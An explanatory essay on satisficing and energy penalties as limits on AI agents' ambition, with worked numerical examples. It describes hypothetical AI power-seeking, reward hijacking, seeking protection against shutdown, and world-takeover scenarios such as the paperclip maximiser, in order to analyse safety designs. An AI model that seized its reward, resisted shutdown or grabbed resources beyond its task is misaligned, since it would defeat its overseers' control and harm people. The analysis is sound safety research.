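# Satisficing and effort penalties as limits on an AI agent's ambition

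## Maximising agents and the wish to limit their ambition

Satisficing and effort penalties are two ways to limit how far an artificial agent goes in pursuit of its objective. An agent is a program that chooses actions to achieve a goal, such as winning at chess, running a warehouse or answering a research question over several days. Much of the theory describes such agents as maximisers, which always pick the option with the highest score. A satisficer accepts any option that is good enough. An agent under an effort penalty may still look for the highest score, but its score falls as it uses more energy, time or computation. Both ideas interest people who work on AI safety because a maximiser has no point at which it has done enough, and a very capable one could do a lot of damage while pursuing a slightly better score.

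### Expected utility

The score is usually expected utility. Each possible outcome of an option gets a utility (a number for how much the chooser values it), and the option's expected utility is the sum of these utilities, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. *The Optimality of Satisficing Solutions* (Hansson and Mayer, 1988) gives an example from puzzle-solving. A solver can take a certain solution of 55 moves, or toss a coin for one of either 10 moves or 90. The coin toss has the shorter average length, at 50 moves. But a solver who badly wants to avoid the 90-move solution might set the utilities at 1.0 for 10 moves, 0.6 for 55 and 0 for 90. The certain option then scores 0.6 and the coin toss scores ½ × 1.0 + ½ × 0 = 0.5, so a maximiser takes the certain one. If the utility of 55 moves were 0.1 instead, the same rule would pick the coin toss, because any caution comes from the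 utilities and not from the rule.

A maximiser has no threshold at which an option counts as good enough. It chooses an option with utility 0.6001 over one with utility 0.6, even if the first takes a thousand times as much work, unless the utilities themselves penalise work.

Giving a maximising agent a small goal may not limit its ambition. Suppose an agent's utility is 1 if at least one paperclip exists and 0 otherwise. After making a paperclip and inspecting it, the agent is 99.9% sure that one exists. A second inspection would make it 99.99% sure, raising its expected utility from 0.999 to 0.9999, so it inspects again, and then perhaps builds a better instrument to inspect with. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described extreme versions of this behaviour in 2014, in stories that *Scheming AIs* (2023) retells. In them, an AI with the goal of making a single paperclip takes over the world,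 and then the galaxies, for the resources to check and re-check its count.

### Slightly wrong objectives, and the uses of power

People rarely know how to write down what they want in a form that a program can score, so they give the agent a proxy objective, a measurable target that stands in for the real one. A commenter on the forum post *Laziness in AI* imagines an AI that values seeing smiles on human faces. It could speak friendly words to everybody or wire everyone's facial muscles into permanent smiles.

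A count of smiles is a decent proxy for happiness. Of a hundred ways of being pleasant to people, the one that produces the most smiles is probably one of the better ones. But if the comparison includes every physically possible way of producing a smile, the wiring plan scores highest. The proxy has not changed, but the search has reached options where its error is enormous. Optimisation pressure is how hard a search pushes towards extreme scores, whether the agent or a training process does the searching. The economist Charles Goodhart put the general point as a law: statistical regularities "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon" them for purposes of control.

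In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020) consider reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to pick actions that earn a high reward. The designers assume that doing the task is the best way to earn it. That assumption fails if the agent can seize control of the reward, neutralise anyone who might interfere, and collect the maximum for the rest of its lifetime. They call this reward hijacking and regard it as the correct behaviour for a reward maximiser.

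*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), the longer journal version by the same three authors, goes through the steps for AIXI, an idealised learner that would need far too much computation to run. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, including the hypothesis that its reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer. That hypothesis is true, so the evidence will probably come to favour it over the others. From then on, if any course of action would take over the world and secure that key, AIXI will find it and carry it out, even without a bug or any hostility towards people.

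*Laziness in AI* argues that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to seek more power, so that it can accomplish the goal, be surer that it has done so, and stop others from getting in the way. Even an AI of human-level intelligence would therefore want more computing power, money, contacts and some protection against being shut down. The goal need not be a bad one, because an agent that has been switched off can neither make paperclips nor cure diseases. Stephen Omohundro made the point in 2008, and Cohen and colleagues summarise it as the Instrumental Convergence Thesis, which holds that an agent with a goal is likely to pursue power, meaning a position from which it is easier to achieve arbitrary goals.

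The informal argument is weaker than it first looks, because it ignores the risks of seeking power. *Scheming AIs* points out that Bostrom's paperclip stories make most sense for a superintelligence that faces no obstacles or trade-offs. In the earlier example, the agent is 99.9% sure of its paperclip. If a bid for more resources would raise that to 99.99% but also carry a 1% chance that alarmed people melt the paperclip down, the bid has an expected utility of about 0.99. That is less than the 0.999 the agent expects without the bid, so the maximiser doesn't make it.

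A modest goal does not guarantee this happy result, though. *Scheming AIs* also has the case of a model that wants at least one paperclip and cannot make any in the time it has. Its expected utility is zero if it stays put, so even a slim chance of gaining power later may be worth taking. A lot therefore turns on how cheap power is for the agent in question and how good its alternatives are, and one would expect greater capability to make power cheaper. (Mathematical results on power-seeking exist too, and they need more careful assumptions than any of this.)

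### Ambition and overreach

An agent's *ambition* is how much of the world, and how much power over it, its chosen goals and plans involve. *Overreach* is action beyond what the task needs, or beyond what the principal (the person or organisation the agent acts for) has authorised. Planning a national electricity grid is ambitious, but an agent does not overreach by doing it if a government asked it to. An agent can also overreach without much ambition, for example by deleting a neighbouring folder when it was asked to tidy only one.

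Some people also want AIs to be ambitious. *Scheming AIs* mentions an argument that dealing with the risks of AI requires AIs with ambitious goals, for instance to carry out a "pivotal act", a single drastic intervention that changes the whole situation. If that is right, even people who worry a great deal about AI will try to build ambitious systems, and an effective limit on ambition will deprive them of something they value.

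Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter give one precise definition of an unambitious agent. They call an act instrumentally useful if it could enable the agent to attain its goal, and they call an agent *unambitious* if affecting the outside world in any particular way is not instrumentally useful to it. Their design, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs in a sealed room with a human operator and maximises only the reward of the current episode, which ends before the door opens. The boxing and short horizon make it unambitious. It has no effort penalty, and inside the room it maximises as hard as any other agent.

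The definition concerns incentives, so it is narrower than ambition in the everyday sense, and the agent also has to *believe* that outside interventions are useless. Cohen and colleagues' proof covers only the long run, and even then they need an assumption about how much memory it takes to model the outside world and a penalty on hypotheses that use a lot of memory. The penalty is meant to influence what the agent believes, though it somewhat resembles a penalty on computation.

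### Simon's satisficer

The idea of stopping at "good enough" began as a theory about people, which Herbert Simon set out in 1955 in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*. He was arguing against the model of "economic man", who knows the possible results of every option, ranks them consistently, and can calculate which option is best. Simon saw no evidence that people do these computations, or even can, when a choice is complex. He wanted a model for creatures with less information and less computing capacity. The summary of his 1953 draft, which has the same title, already includes the phrase "limited computational ability".

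Simon's replacement sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory. Someone selling a house might treat $15,000 as an acceptable price. Offers come in one at a time, and the seller takes the first that meets this threshold, which Simon called the aspiration level. He recognised the objection that $16,000 and $25,000 may both be very satisfactory, yet a rational seller would prefer $25,000. One of his answers was that the seller may have to accept or refuse the first offer before seeing the second.

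Chess shows more clearly how much searching the rule saves. Simon estimated that sixteen moves from a middle-game position, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. By looking for a clearly good move instead of the best one, he needed to examine fewer than a hundred variations in each of two such positions. In a companion paper of 1956, "Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment", he wrote that organisms adapt well enough to "satisfice" but do not generally optimise. His Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), still described satisficing models as those that give good enough decisions with a reasonable amount of computation.

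Satisficing was a way of coping with limited mental capacity, and nobody offered it as a safety device. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, review more than sixty years of research and find that satisficing typically does worse than optimising when the options, outcomes and probabilities are all known. It can do better when some of these are unknown, or when the problem is too large to solve. Simon's reason for satisficing therefore gets weaker as an agent gets better at prediction and calculation. The safety reason gets stronger as those abilities improve, so it needs a separate argument.

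In the 1955 paper, Simon expected the aspiration level, the threshold for accepting an option, to rise when satisfactory options are easy to find. A very capable agent finds most things easily, so if it is built with this feature, its threshold may keep climbing. This should worry anyone who hopes to apply Simon's model to such agents unchanged.

In his appendix, he also shows that a seller who knows the probabilities of future offers can set the threshold to maximise the expected sale price. Suppose that there are three days left, that each brings one offer of $10,000 or $20,000 with equal probability, and that the house must be sold by the third. Waiting until the third day is worth $15,000 on average, so that is the right threshold for the second day. Reaching the second day with the house unsold is then worth ½ × $20,000 + ½ × $15,000 = $17,500 on average, which is the right threshold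 for the first. A seller who uses these thresholds takes the first offer above the threshold for that day, as a satisficer would, but is still a maximiser. The exact definition of satisficing therefore matters, because an observer can't tell the two kinds of agent apart just by seeing them stop at a threshold.

### The case for laziness

The informal case for effort penalties also starts from people. *Laziness in AI* observes that humans do not usually spend sixty years at full capacity gathering resources and bending humanity to their will, even though more power would help with most of what they want. Lack of intelligence cannot explain this if the comparison is with a human-level AI. The paper's explanation is motivation: people like comfort, dislike hard work and are content to do what everyone else does. Lazy people can still be nice and willing to answer questions, so the proposal is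 to build an AI like them.

This argument is partly right. People of similar intelligence differ widely in how much power they seek, so motive must matter a good deal. But much human restraint may also be a sensible response to poor odds. One person who sets out to rule the world faces billions of others who are about as clever, and will almost certainly fail. An AI with better odds would not have the same reason for restraint. Laziness in the author's sense would have to hold the agent back even when power was easy to get, and human experience offers far fewer examples of that.

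The trait is also hard to turn into a utility function. The post suggests that, at any given time, half of the AI's utility should depend on not working above a certain threshold in the next hour. An agent that idles through the first hour has permanently secured 50% of its utility, then 75% after the second and 87.5% after the third. The post doesn't specify how much utility the actual task provides. Suppose it provides a tenth of the total, needs one hour of hard work and can wait, while the idle hours divide up the rest in the same halving pattern. By working hard, the agent would then lose 45% of the total in the first hour, about 6% in the fourth or less than 0.1% in the tenth. A maximiser with this utility function would put the work off for a while and then do it at full strength.

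### Where a limit can go

Commenters on the post distinguish two kinds of "laziness", limiting the effort spent reaching a goal and limiting the effort spent working out how to reach it. Satisficing is a third way to limit an agent, and the paperclip agent can illustrate all three.

Under a limit on the *outcome wanted*, an agent needs only to be 99% sure of one paperclip, so a further inspection adds nothing. The limit does not, by itself, determine how the agent should get to 99%.

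One way to limit an agent's ambition is to penalise each candidate goal for the physical energy it would need, which counts heavily against filling the galaxy with inspection equipment. A related proposal, an impact measure, instead penalises how much the agent changes the world. The two can give quite different answers, since an action that uses little energy sometimes changes a great deal.

A limit on the *search for plans* penalises the agent for the computation it uses to decide what to do. Hansson and Mayer describe a general choosing between two colonels, one who can produce a brilliant and safe battle plan in three days and one who can produce a somewhat risky plan in under three hours. If time matters enough, the quicker colonel is the better choice despite his worse plan. Simon considered a similar idea in 1955. He wrote that if one could measure both the pay-off and the cost of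 discovering alternatives, one could rank the alternatives by a weighted sum of the two, and there would be an optimal degree of persistence. He set the idea aside because people generally do not know these costs, but the designer of an AI agent can at least measure the computation it uses.

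## What satisficing means: three definitions that behave differently

Simon's house seller takes the first offer above a threshold. A rule for an AI agent must also specify whether the threshold applies to each outcome or to the average over outcomes, and which option the agent takes when several are good enough. People fill these gaps in at least three ways. Suppose an agent makes paperclips, its utility u is the number of paperclips it ends up with, and its target is nine.

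- A *capped maximiser* counts paperclips only up to the ninth and maximises the expected value of that count, E[min(u, 9)], where min(u, 9) is the smaller of u and 9.
- A *threshold satisficer* accepts any option whose expected number of paperclips is at least nine, so its test is E[u] ≥ 9.
- A *sequential satisficer* considers options one at a time, in some order, and takes the first acceptable one, as Simon's seller does.

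The capped maximiser and the threshold satisficer have similar definitions. The capped maximiser cuts off each outcome's utility at nine and then averages, while the threshold satisficer averages first and then compares the result with nine. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong (2011) reserves the word "satisficer" for the threshold satisficer. He describes an agent that is content with a certain level of utility, as opposed to *expected* utility, as a maximiser with a bounded utility function. Some of his readers used "satisficer" for the capped agent, and much of the discussion under his post consists of people finding out that they had different agents in mind.

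### Nine paperclips, more or less

Armstrong's example is an agent that stops once it is 90% sure that it has built ten paperclips. If it has built none in the other 10% of cases, the expected number is 0.9 × 10 = 9, which just meets the threshold. The capped maximiser places no value on the tenth paperclip, so it values the same situation at 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 and would prefer nine paperclips for certain.

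A commenter on the post found a much worse case, a gamble with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips and nothing otherwise. Its expected value is 10⁻¹⁰⁰ × 10¹⁰¹ = 10, so the threshold satisficer accepts it, even though it will almost certainly get no paperclips. The capped maximiser values the gamble at 9 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which is practically nothing.

| Option | E[u] | Threshold satisficer | E[min(u, 9)] |
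|---|---|---|---|
| Eight for certain | 8 | rejects | 8 |
| Nine for certain | 9 | accepts | 9 |
| Ten with probability 90%, otherwise none | 9 | accepts | 8.1 |
| Twenty for certain | 20 | accepts | 9 |
| 10¹⁰¹ with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰, otherwise none | 10 | accepts | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |

The threshold satisficer rejects a guaranteed eight paperclips but accepts a gamble that will almost certainly produce none. Anyone who asked for nine would presumably prefer the eight. A threshold on average utility is therefore a poor definition of "good enough" whenever some outcome has enormous utility, because a minute chance of that outcome can lift the average over any threshold.

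One repair is to put the threshold on a probability. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026) describes an algorithm by Reverdy and colleagues in which the agent stops exploring once its chosen option meets the required level with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where the designer picks δ. With a required level of nine paperclips and δ = 0.1, a 90% chance of ten paperclips still passes and the gamble fails. Another repair is to cap the utility before applying the threshold. For example, an agent that accepts anything with E[min(u, 9)] of at least 8 would accept any option in the table except the gamble. Both repairs keep the agent from accepting tiny chances of huge pay-offs, but neither determines which of the remaining options it takes.

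### Why a cap does not stop the maximising

The capped maximiser gets all the cases in the table right, but a cap on utility does not always limit an agent's effort. *Mild optimization*, a page on the AI alignment website Arbital, gives a counterexample. Mild optimisation means pursuing a goal without searching for extreme solutions, so an agent asked to paint one car pink would paint one and stop. Suppose that the agent's utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, which is about as strict as a cap can be. A plan that succeeds with probability 0.9999 still ranks above one with probability 0.999, so the agent has the same reason to go on as the one that kept inspecting its single paperclip.

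The cap may not even stop the agent from making more than nine paperclips. Suppose that each paperclip independently has a 1% chance of being defective, and the agent can't tell which ones are. Nine paperclips then give an expected capped count of 8.91. A spare tenth raises this to about 8.9956, and an eleventh to about 8.9998. Each further spare raises the expected count slightly, but it never reaches exactly 9. Bostrom calls the general pattern infrastructure profusion. The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 12* summarise it as redirecting most resources to infrastructure in pursuit of some goal, even an apparently self-limiting one.

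How far would this go? Arbital has a one-sentence argument that it would go all the way. The argument uses the erg, a unit of energy equal to a ten-millionth of a joule, and it has three premises when spelled out:

1. The agent takes an option only if it ranks no available option higher.
2. For any option that leaves some energy unused, there is another that needs one more erg and that the agent ranks higher.
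3. As long as energy is left, the agent is able to carry out that other option.

Now suppose that the agent settles on a plan that leaves some energy over. By premise 2 there is a plan that uses one more erg and that it ranks higher. By premise 3 it could carry that plan out, and by premise 1 it would not then have settled on the plan it did. So the plan it settles on leaves no energy over. (Arbital states premise 2 for every option without exception. That is slightly too strong if the supply of energy is finite, because nothing can come after the option that uses all of it.)

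The argument is valid, so any disagreement must be with its premises. Premise 3 is false of any agent that people could stop, though it becomes more plausible as the agent becomes more capable. Premise 2 seems doubtful after enough inspections, because the remaining doubt about the car may be of a kind that no inspection can reduce, such as doubt about a flaw that all the agent's instruments share. Seizing more energy also carries the risks of any bid for power. But premise 2 requires only that the next erg have one helpful use, and a capable agent is good at finding such uses. If the premise fails only after the agent has used most of a country's electricity, it fails too late to prevent the harm.

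An effort penalty makes premise 2 false. Suppose that every inspection of the car reduces the agent's utility by 0.0001. The inspection that raises the probability of a pink car from 0.999 to 0.9999 gains 0.0009 and is worth doing. The next one, from 0.9999 to 0.99999, gains only 0.00009, which is less than the penalty, so the agent stops. The agent is still a maximiser, and a better-inspected car is still an option, but the agent no longer ranks that option higher once the penalty is subtracted.

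In this example, the penalty works partly because the cap makes the gains shrink. An agent that gets an uncapped utility of 1 per paperclip and loses 0.1 for the energy used to make it gains 0.9 every time, so it never has a reason to stop.

The threshold satisficer instead violates premise 1. It can settle for what it has even when it predicts that one more erg would produce a slightly better outcome. The cap on its own is compatible with each of the three premises.

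### What a threshold leaves open

Armstrong thinks satisficers are appealing in theory because once his agent is 90% sure of ten paperclips, it has no reason to build more or to count the ones it has. The drawback is that it also has no reason to avoid doing either.

Arbital considers an agent that may carry out any policy with an expected utility of at least 0.95, where a pink car is worth 1. Painting the car and walking away probably qualifies, but a policy that uses enormous effort to make a pink car 99.999999% certain also qualifies. The rule therefore permits mild behaviour without requiring it. Arbital adds that the rule probably also allows the agent to replace itself with a maximiser, which is a separate problem.

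A satisficer with a target of nine paperclips ranks every plan that yields nine or more on average equally. A commenter on Armstrong's 2011 post argued that a satisficer can expect exact ties like this all the time, although they are rare for a maximiser. This seems right, and it means that whatever breaks these ties determines nearly everything about how a satisficer behaves.

One natural tie-breaker, taking the acceptable option with the highest expected utility, turns the agent back into a maximiser. Designers could easily do this without noticing because, as Arbital points out, at many steps in an agent's thinking it is just as easy to take the highest-ranked solution as a random high-ranking one.

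A satisficer that aims for an expected nine paperclips, and picks the option that overshoots this target least, can still choose a wild gamble. A 9 × 10⁻¹⁰¹ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips has an expected value of exactly 9, the same as nine paperclips for certain. Another commenter suggested favouring the fastest option, since people usually want satisfaction quickly. Someone replied that this makes the agent a maximiser of speed, and the fastest way to get nine paperclips may be to take them from a colleague's desk. Quantilizers and aspiration-based agents are partly attempts at a better rule for choosing among options that meet the target.

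Adding requirements makes the set of acceptable options smaller. One participant in the 2011 discussion argued that an agent which must do well enough on hundreds of things people care about would struggle to meet all those targets while ruining something nobody had listed, because most of these things are connected. This seems plausible, but how much it helps is unclear. Another participant replied that several thresholds can be reduced to one by subtracting each target from its utility, taking the smallest result, and requiring the expected value of that to be above zero. This combined test is stricter than testing each average separately. Suppose the targets are nine paperclips and nine staples, and the agent tosses a coin to decide whether to make eighteen paperclips or eighteen staples. Each average is nine, so the agent passes both separate tests, but it always ends up nine short on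 one target and so fails the combined test. An agent that passes the combined test may still have thousands of plans to choose from.

Armstrong returned to the tie problem in 2015, in *Satisficers' undefined behaviour*. In 2011 he had worried that a satisficer might turn itself into a maximiser, but he now wrote that the real problem is that its behaviour is undefined. In his example, an agent's utility grows with the square of the number of paperclips it builds, includes extra rewards after 10¹⁰⁰ of them, and after 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ also depends, very slightly, on the number of human frowns. The agent needs an expected utility of only 0.5, and in one minute it can press a button that makes a single paperclip.

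If utility is simply the square of the number of paperclips, one paperclip is worth 1, so pressing the button is enough to meet the target. In the minute before pressing it, the agent could rewrite itself as a program that does nothing but press buttons, write a giant work of Harry Potter fan fiction, or send out another agent to turn the universe into cream cheese. If it then presses the button, it still meets the target. Armstrong says we imagine satisficers doing the minimum required to reach a goal but never specify what "minimum required" means, so anyone who wants that behaviour has to build it in deliberately.

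The example doesn't show that the cream cheese outcome is likely. A real agent has some procedure for choosing among acceptable options, and most procedures one can think of would just press the button. Armstrong argues that the definition doesn't specify this procedure, so calling an agent a satisficer gives no assurance about how it will behave.

One commenter on the 2015 post replied that satisficers are well defined if they are maximisers with complicated utility functions. For some problems, finding the best solution would take impractically long, while a much faster method gets within 5% of it. An agent could be a satisficer that accepts any solution within that 5%, or it could maximise a utility function that penalises computer time. Another commenter gave the example of someone who would rather write fan fiction but needs the pay from a paperclip job. That person will make just enough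 paperclips to keep the job, which standard utility theory predicts without a separate concept of satisficing.

That does define the behaviour. If the agent's score is E[min(u, 9)] minus a penalty for the work involved, it does the least work that makes it fairly sure of nine paperclips, and it leaves out the cream cheese because the extra work wouldn't raise its score. But the agent is now a maximiser, so it will find and exploit any mistake in the penalty. If the penalty covers only the agent's own computing time, for instance, a plan that hands the work to another machine incurs little penalty, whatever that machine does.

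This also differs from Armstrong's satisficer. A threshold satisficer with a target of nine is indifferent between eighteen paperclips for certain and a coin toss between eighteen and none, because the averages are eighteen and nine, and both meet the target. Any maximiser that values eighteen paperclips above none must prefer the certain eighteen, because the coin toss gives it only half the chance of getting them. In the 2011 discussion, a commenter proposed a utility of nine whenever the expected number of paperclips is at least nine, and otherwise equal to the expected number. Armstrong answered that this was just a maximiser with a bounded utility function, which is slightly wrong because the proposal applies the cap after the averaging. The proposal is a threshold satisficer with an added rule for what to do below the threshold.

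It is also unclear when a threshold satisficer should apply its test. An agent that is 90% sure of ten paperclips today may learn tomorrow that half of them have rusted. As someone in the 2011 discussion pointed out, an agent required never to let its expected utility fall back below the threshold will blind itself or switch itself off once it gets there, because its estimate can't fall without new information.

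### Stopping at the first acceptable option

A sequential satisficer takes the first acceptable option it finds, so the search order, rather than a tie-breaking rule, determines which one it chooses. Depending on that order, it could choose any option that a threshold satisficer with the same test might accept.

Simon's house seller does not choose the order in which offers arrive, but an AI that makes plans has to generate its own options, in an order that depends on how people designed and trained it. Suppose there are three ways to get nine paperclips: buy a box from the usual supplier, bend some wire in the workshop, or seize the supplier's factory. An agent that starts with what people normally do buys the box. An agent designed to consider the most productive plans first starts with the factory, finds that this meets the target, and stops, so it makes the same choice as a maximiser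 after examining only one option. Designers have an ordinary reason to build the second kind of agent, because looking at promising options first saves time.

A random order is safer, though how much safer depends on the target. Imagine a million possible plans, of which 1,000 would produce enough paperclips. Ten of those 1,000 are harmful, and these ten happen to produce the most. A maximiser takes a harmful plan for certain. A sequential satisficer that goes through the million in random order is equally likely to come to any of the 1,000 first, so it takes a harmful plan with a probability of 1%. If someone then raises the target until only the twenty most productive plans qualify, the ten harmful ones are still among them, and the probability rises to 50%. An agent whose target climbs in the way Simon expected could therefore become more dangerous without any change in how it searches.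 (How long to search when searching itself has a price is a separate question, known as optimal stopping.)

Researchers have studied this kind of satisficing formally in the bandit problem, a simple setting in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several actions and receives a reward of 1 or 0 with a probability it does not know. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (Tamatsukuri and Takahashi, 2018) describes the standard definition as exploring until some action's value is above the aspiration level, then sticking with that action. The simplest version in the paper picks at random as long as every action's average reward is below the level. Once some action's average is above it, the agent picks the action with the highest average so far. So even a standard satisficer can include a small maximising step, among the actions it has tried.

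Their preferred rule scores each action by multiplying the number of times the agent has tried it by the gap between its average reward and the aspiration level. Suppose one action has averaged 0.4 over seven tries and another 0.6 over two. With an aspiration level of 0.3, both are satisfactory, and they score 7 × 0.1 = 0.7 and 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. The agent chooses the first action, which it has tried more often, even though the second has the higher average reward.

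A preference for well-tried options is close to what one would want from a cautious agent. But it is meant to guard against actions that look good only because of a few lucky results, and it would easily allow a harmful action with a reliable reward. The preference is also weak, since the better action would have scored 0.9 and won if it had kept its average over three tries instead of two.

The same rule reverses the preference when no action is good enough. If the aspiration level is 0.7, the two scores become 7 × −0.3 = −2.1 and 2 × −0.1 = −0.2, and the agent chooses the action it has tried less. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi prove that an agent using the rule will eventually choose only satisfactory actions, if any exist. Shinriki and colleagues show that the agent keeps exploring when the level is unattainable, and in their simulations it lost less reward if it could adjust the level based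 on the evidence.

In a bandit problem, endless exploration only wastes some reward, because the designer has fixed the list of actions in advance. An agent that can invent new plans has no such list, so if its target were slightly out of reach, it would keep abandoning familiar methods for untried ones. A target just within reach causes a different problem. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi note that if the aspiration level lies between the values of the best and second-best actions, only the best is satisfactory, so satisficing is the same as optimising.

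## Penalising goals for the energy they need

A satisficer has no reason to avoid extra work, and a capped maximiser usually has some small reason to do more of it. With a penalty on every unit of work, the agent can reach a point where the next step isn't worth taking. In September 2022, Jon Garcia suggested one way to do this in a comment on Richard Henage's post *Laziness in AI*. An agent would predict how many joules of energy it needs to reach each candidate goal. It could then pass over a very satisfying goal for a less satisfying one that needs much less energy.

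Garcia did not write down a formula, but the simplest version is

score(g) = V(g) − λE(g)

Here g is a candidate goal, V(g) is how much the agent values reaching it, and E(g) is the energy it expects to need, in megajoules (MJ, millions of joules). The designer sets λ (lambda), the penalty per megajoule of energy, in units of value. The agent pursues the goal with the highest score. Doing nothing is always an option, and it scores 0 if it has no value and needs no energy.

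### Choosing a goal and choosing a plan

The formula limits ambition only if the agent can choose a lesser goal. When the goal is fixed, V is the same for every plan that reaches it, so the penalty only selects the plan that needs the least energy. An agent with the fixed goal of wiring everybody's face into a smile would still wire every face, using as little energy as possible.

*Non-conflicting Energy Minimization in Reinforcement Learning based Robot Control* (Peri, Perincherry and colleagues, 2025) describes the common practice in robotics of adding an energy penalty, multiplied by a weight λ, to the task reward. With λ = 0.1, a simulated dog learned to crawl when the task was running, although the same weight worked well when the task was walking.

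Peri and colleagues count the crawling as a failure, since they want a robot to use the least energy *necessary* for its task. At each training step, their method, PEGrad, calculates which change to the robot's controller would save energy, removes the part that would, to a first approximation, affect the task reward, and applies the rest. Over ten simulated tasks, this cut energy use by 64% compared with training without a penalty, while performance stayed about the same.

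The crawling dog is the more interesting result for someone worried about overreach. It settled for less because doing more took too much energy, which is the effect Garcia's proposal is meant to have. PEGrad always puts the task ahead of saving energy, so it would reduce the electricity used by the face-wiring project without making the project any smaller.

### Friendly words and wired faces

Garcia also came up with the earlier example of the AI that values smiles. He expected wiring up people's faces to need much more energy than speaking friendly words, so a lazy AI might prefer to speak. He gave no figures. The ones below are invented for illustration.

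| Goal | V | E | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly words | 60 | 1 MJ | 60 | 59.95 |
| Wired faces | 100 | 1,000 MJ | 100 | 50 |

Wiring faces is worth 40 more than speaking friendly words but needs 999 MJ more energy. The AI therefore wires faces if λ is below 40/999, or about 0.04 per MJ, and speaks friendly words if λ is above that.

Now suppose that better technology halves the energy needed for wiring, to 500 MJ. At λ = 0.05 the wiring scores 100 − 25 = 75 and is again the highest-scoring option, although the AI's values and the penalty rate haven't changed. At this rate, the wiring scores highest as soon as it needs less than 801 MJ. An energy saving of a fifth is ordinary engineering, and a capable AI might find one without help.

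A higher energy penalty λ gives more protection. At λ = 1 the words score 59, and the wiring scores higher only if it needs less than 41 MJ, which would take a 24-fold reduction in its energy use. At λ = 10 it would take a 200-fold reduction. But if λ is above 60, the penalty on the words exceeds their value and the AI does nothing. If the wiring ever needs less than about 1.67 MJ, no value of λ makes the AI choose the words.

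Garcia's assumption about which goal needs more energy also depends on how far ahead the AI looks. The effect of friendly words wears off, so the AI has to keep repeating them, but it only has to wire a smile in place once. If the words use 1 MJ a day and the wiring uses 1,000 MJ in total, the words will have used more energy in less than three years. A lazy AI that looks far enough ahead would then prefer the wiring.

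### Setting the price

The price must be low enough for the modest goal to beat doing nothing and high enough for it to beat the extreme goal. If the modest goal has value V₁ and needs energy E₁, and the extreme goal has V₂ and E₂, the condition is

(V₂ − V₁)/(E₂ − E₁) < λ < V₁/E₁

In the smiles example, this allows any λ between about 0.04 and 60, so the highest safe value is about 1,500 times the lowest. A designer could start with a λ high enough that the AI does nothing, then keep halving it. The AI would speak friendly words at about ten settings before it turned to wiring, which should be enough for somebody to notice and stop.

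This result is encouraging, but it depends partly on the AI having only two goals to choose from. Suppose the AI also considers wiring the faces in a single town, with V = 70 and E = 20 MJ. This goal scores higher than friendly words whenever the penalty per MJ is below 10/19, or about 0.53.

If the designer starts at 60 and keeps halving, the AI now wires the town at four of the ten settings, leaving only six safe. An AI that can invent its own goals will find many more intermediate goals like these.

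How strongly λ discourages energy use also depends on the scale of V. If a designer multiplies every value by ten and leaves λ alone, the energy penalty becomes ten times weaker relative to the agent's goals. The risk of such a mismatch is small when a person has written V down, but larger when V comes from training and nobody knows its scale.

Experience with robots suggests that a workable penalty weight often exists but depends on the task. For a simulated humanoid learning to sit, Peri and colleagues found that penalty weights of 0.01 and 0.1 did equally well, whereas for the running dog they gave very different results. *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports a test in which a simulated four-legged robot had to move forward at 1.5 metres per second. Penalty weights of 3 to 4 cut its power consumption by more than 30%, but it followed the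 speed command slightly less accurately. With weights above 10, training failed.

Penalising energy use too heavily can also produce an agent that stands still. *Understanding reinforcement learned crowds* (2022) considers simulated pedestrians whose reward is the negative of the energy they use. A pedestrian uses some energy even at rest, so walking to the destination, where the penalty ends, should earn a higher total reward than standing still. Suppose that standing uses 1 unit of energy per step, walking uses 2, and the destination is 100 steps away. Over 1,000 steps, standing still uses 1,000 units and walking to the destination uses only 200.

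But designers commonly discount the future, for example by making each step count for 1% less than the one before. The total penalty for standing is then about 100, because distant steps hardly count. The penalty for walking is about 127, because nearly all of it comes early. The best policy is therefore to stand still, and the paper reports the same result for its own energy model at this discount rate.

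*Reward Function Design for Crowd Simulation via Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes how an agent can end up standing still even when walking would be better. Early in training, the agent doesn't know how to reach its destination, so moving uses energy and gains it nothing. It learns to slow down and eventually stops. A pedestrian that stands still is harmless, but nobody would use it, so designers would be under pressure to lower the energy penalty.

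### How value grows with scale

The smiles example has a few separate goals. Many other goals vary in amount, such as making n paperclips, and how much the agent does then depends mostly on the shape of V. Suppose each paperclip takes energy e to make, so the agent incurs a penalty of λe per paperclip.

If V is proportional to n, say V = vn, the score is (v − λe)n. The agent makes no paperclips when λe is above v and as many as it can when λe is below v. A tiny change in λ, or in the factory's efficiency, can switch the agent between the two.

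If each further paperclip is worth less than the last, the agent stops somewhere in between. Take V = ln(1 + n), where ln is the natural logarithm. The next paperclip is then worth about 1/(1 + n), and the agent stops when this has fallen to λe, which happens at

n = 1/(λe) − 1

At λe = 0.01 it makes 99 paperclips. When the energy per paperclip halves, it makes 199.

The penalty limits this agent's energy use very well, but doesn't limit what it does with the energy. Its total energy use is ne = 1/λ − e, which hardly changes as e falls. With λ = 0.01 per MJ, it uses 99 MJ at 1 MJ per paperclip and 99.5 MJ at 0.5 MJ per paperclip. If a paperclip needed only a thousandth of a megajoule, the agent would make 99,999 of them and still use less than 100 MJ.

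A value that stops rising altogether gives a much firmer limit. The table compares four shapes. In the last row, a paperclip has a 1% chance of being defective, as in the earlier example of the agent that makes spares.

| Value of n paperclips | Made at λe = 0.01 | Made at λe = 0.005 | Made at λe = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.008n | none | as many as possible | as many as possible |
| ln(1 + n) | 99 | 199 | 99,999 |
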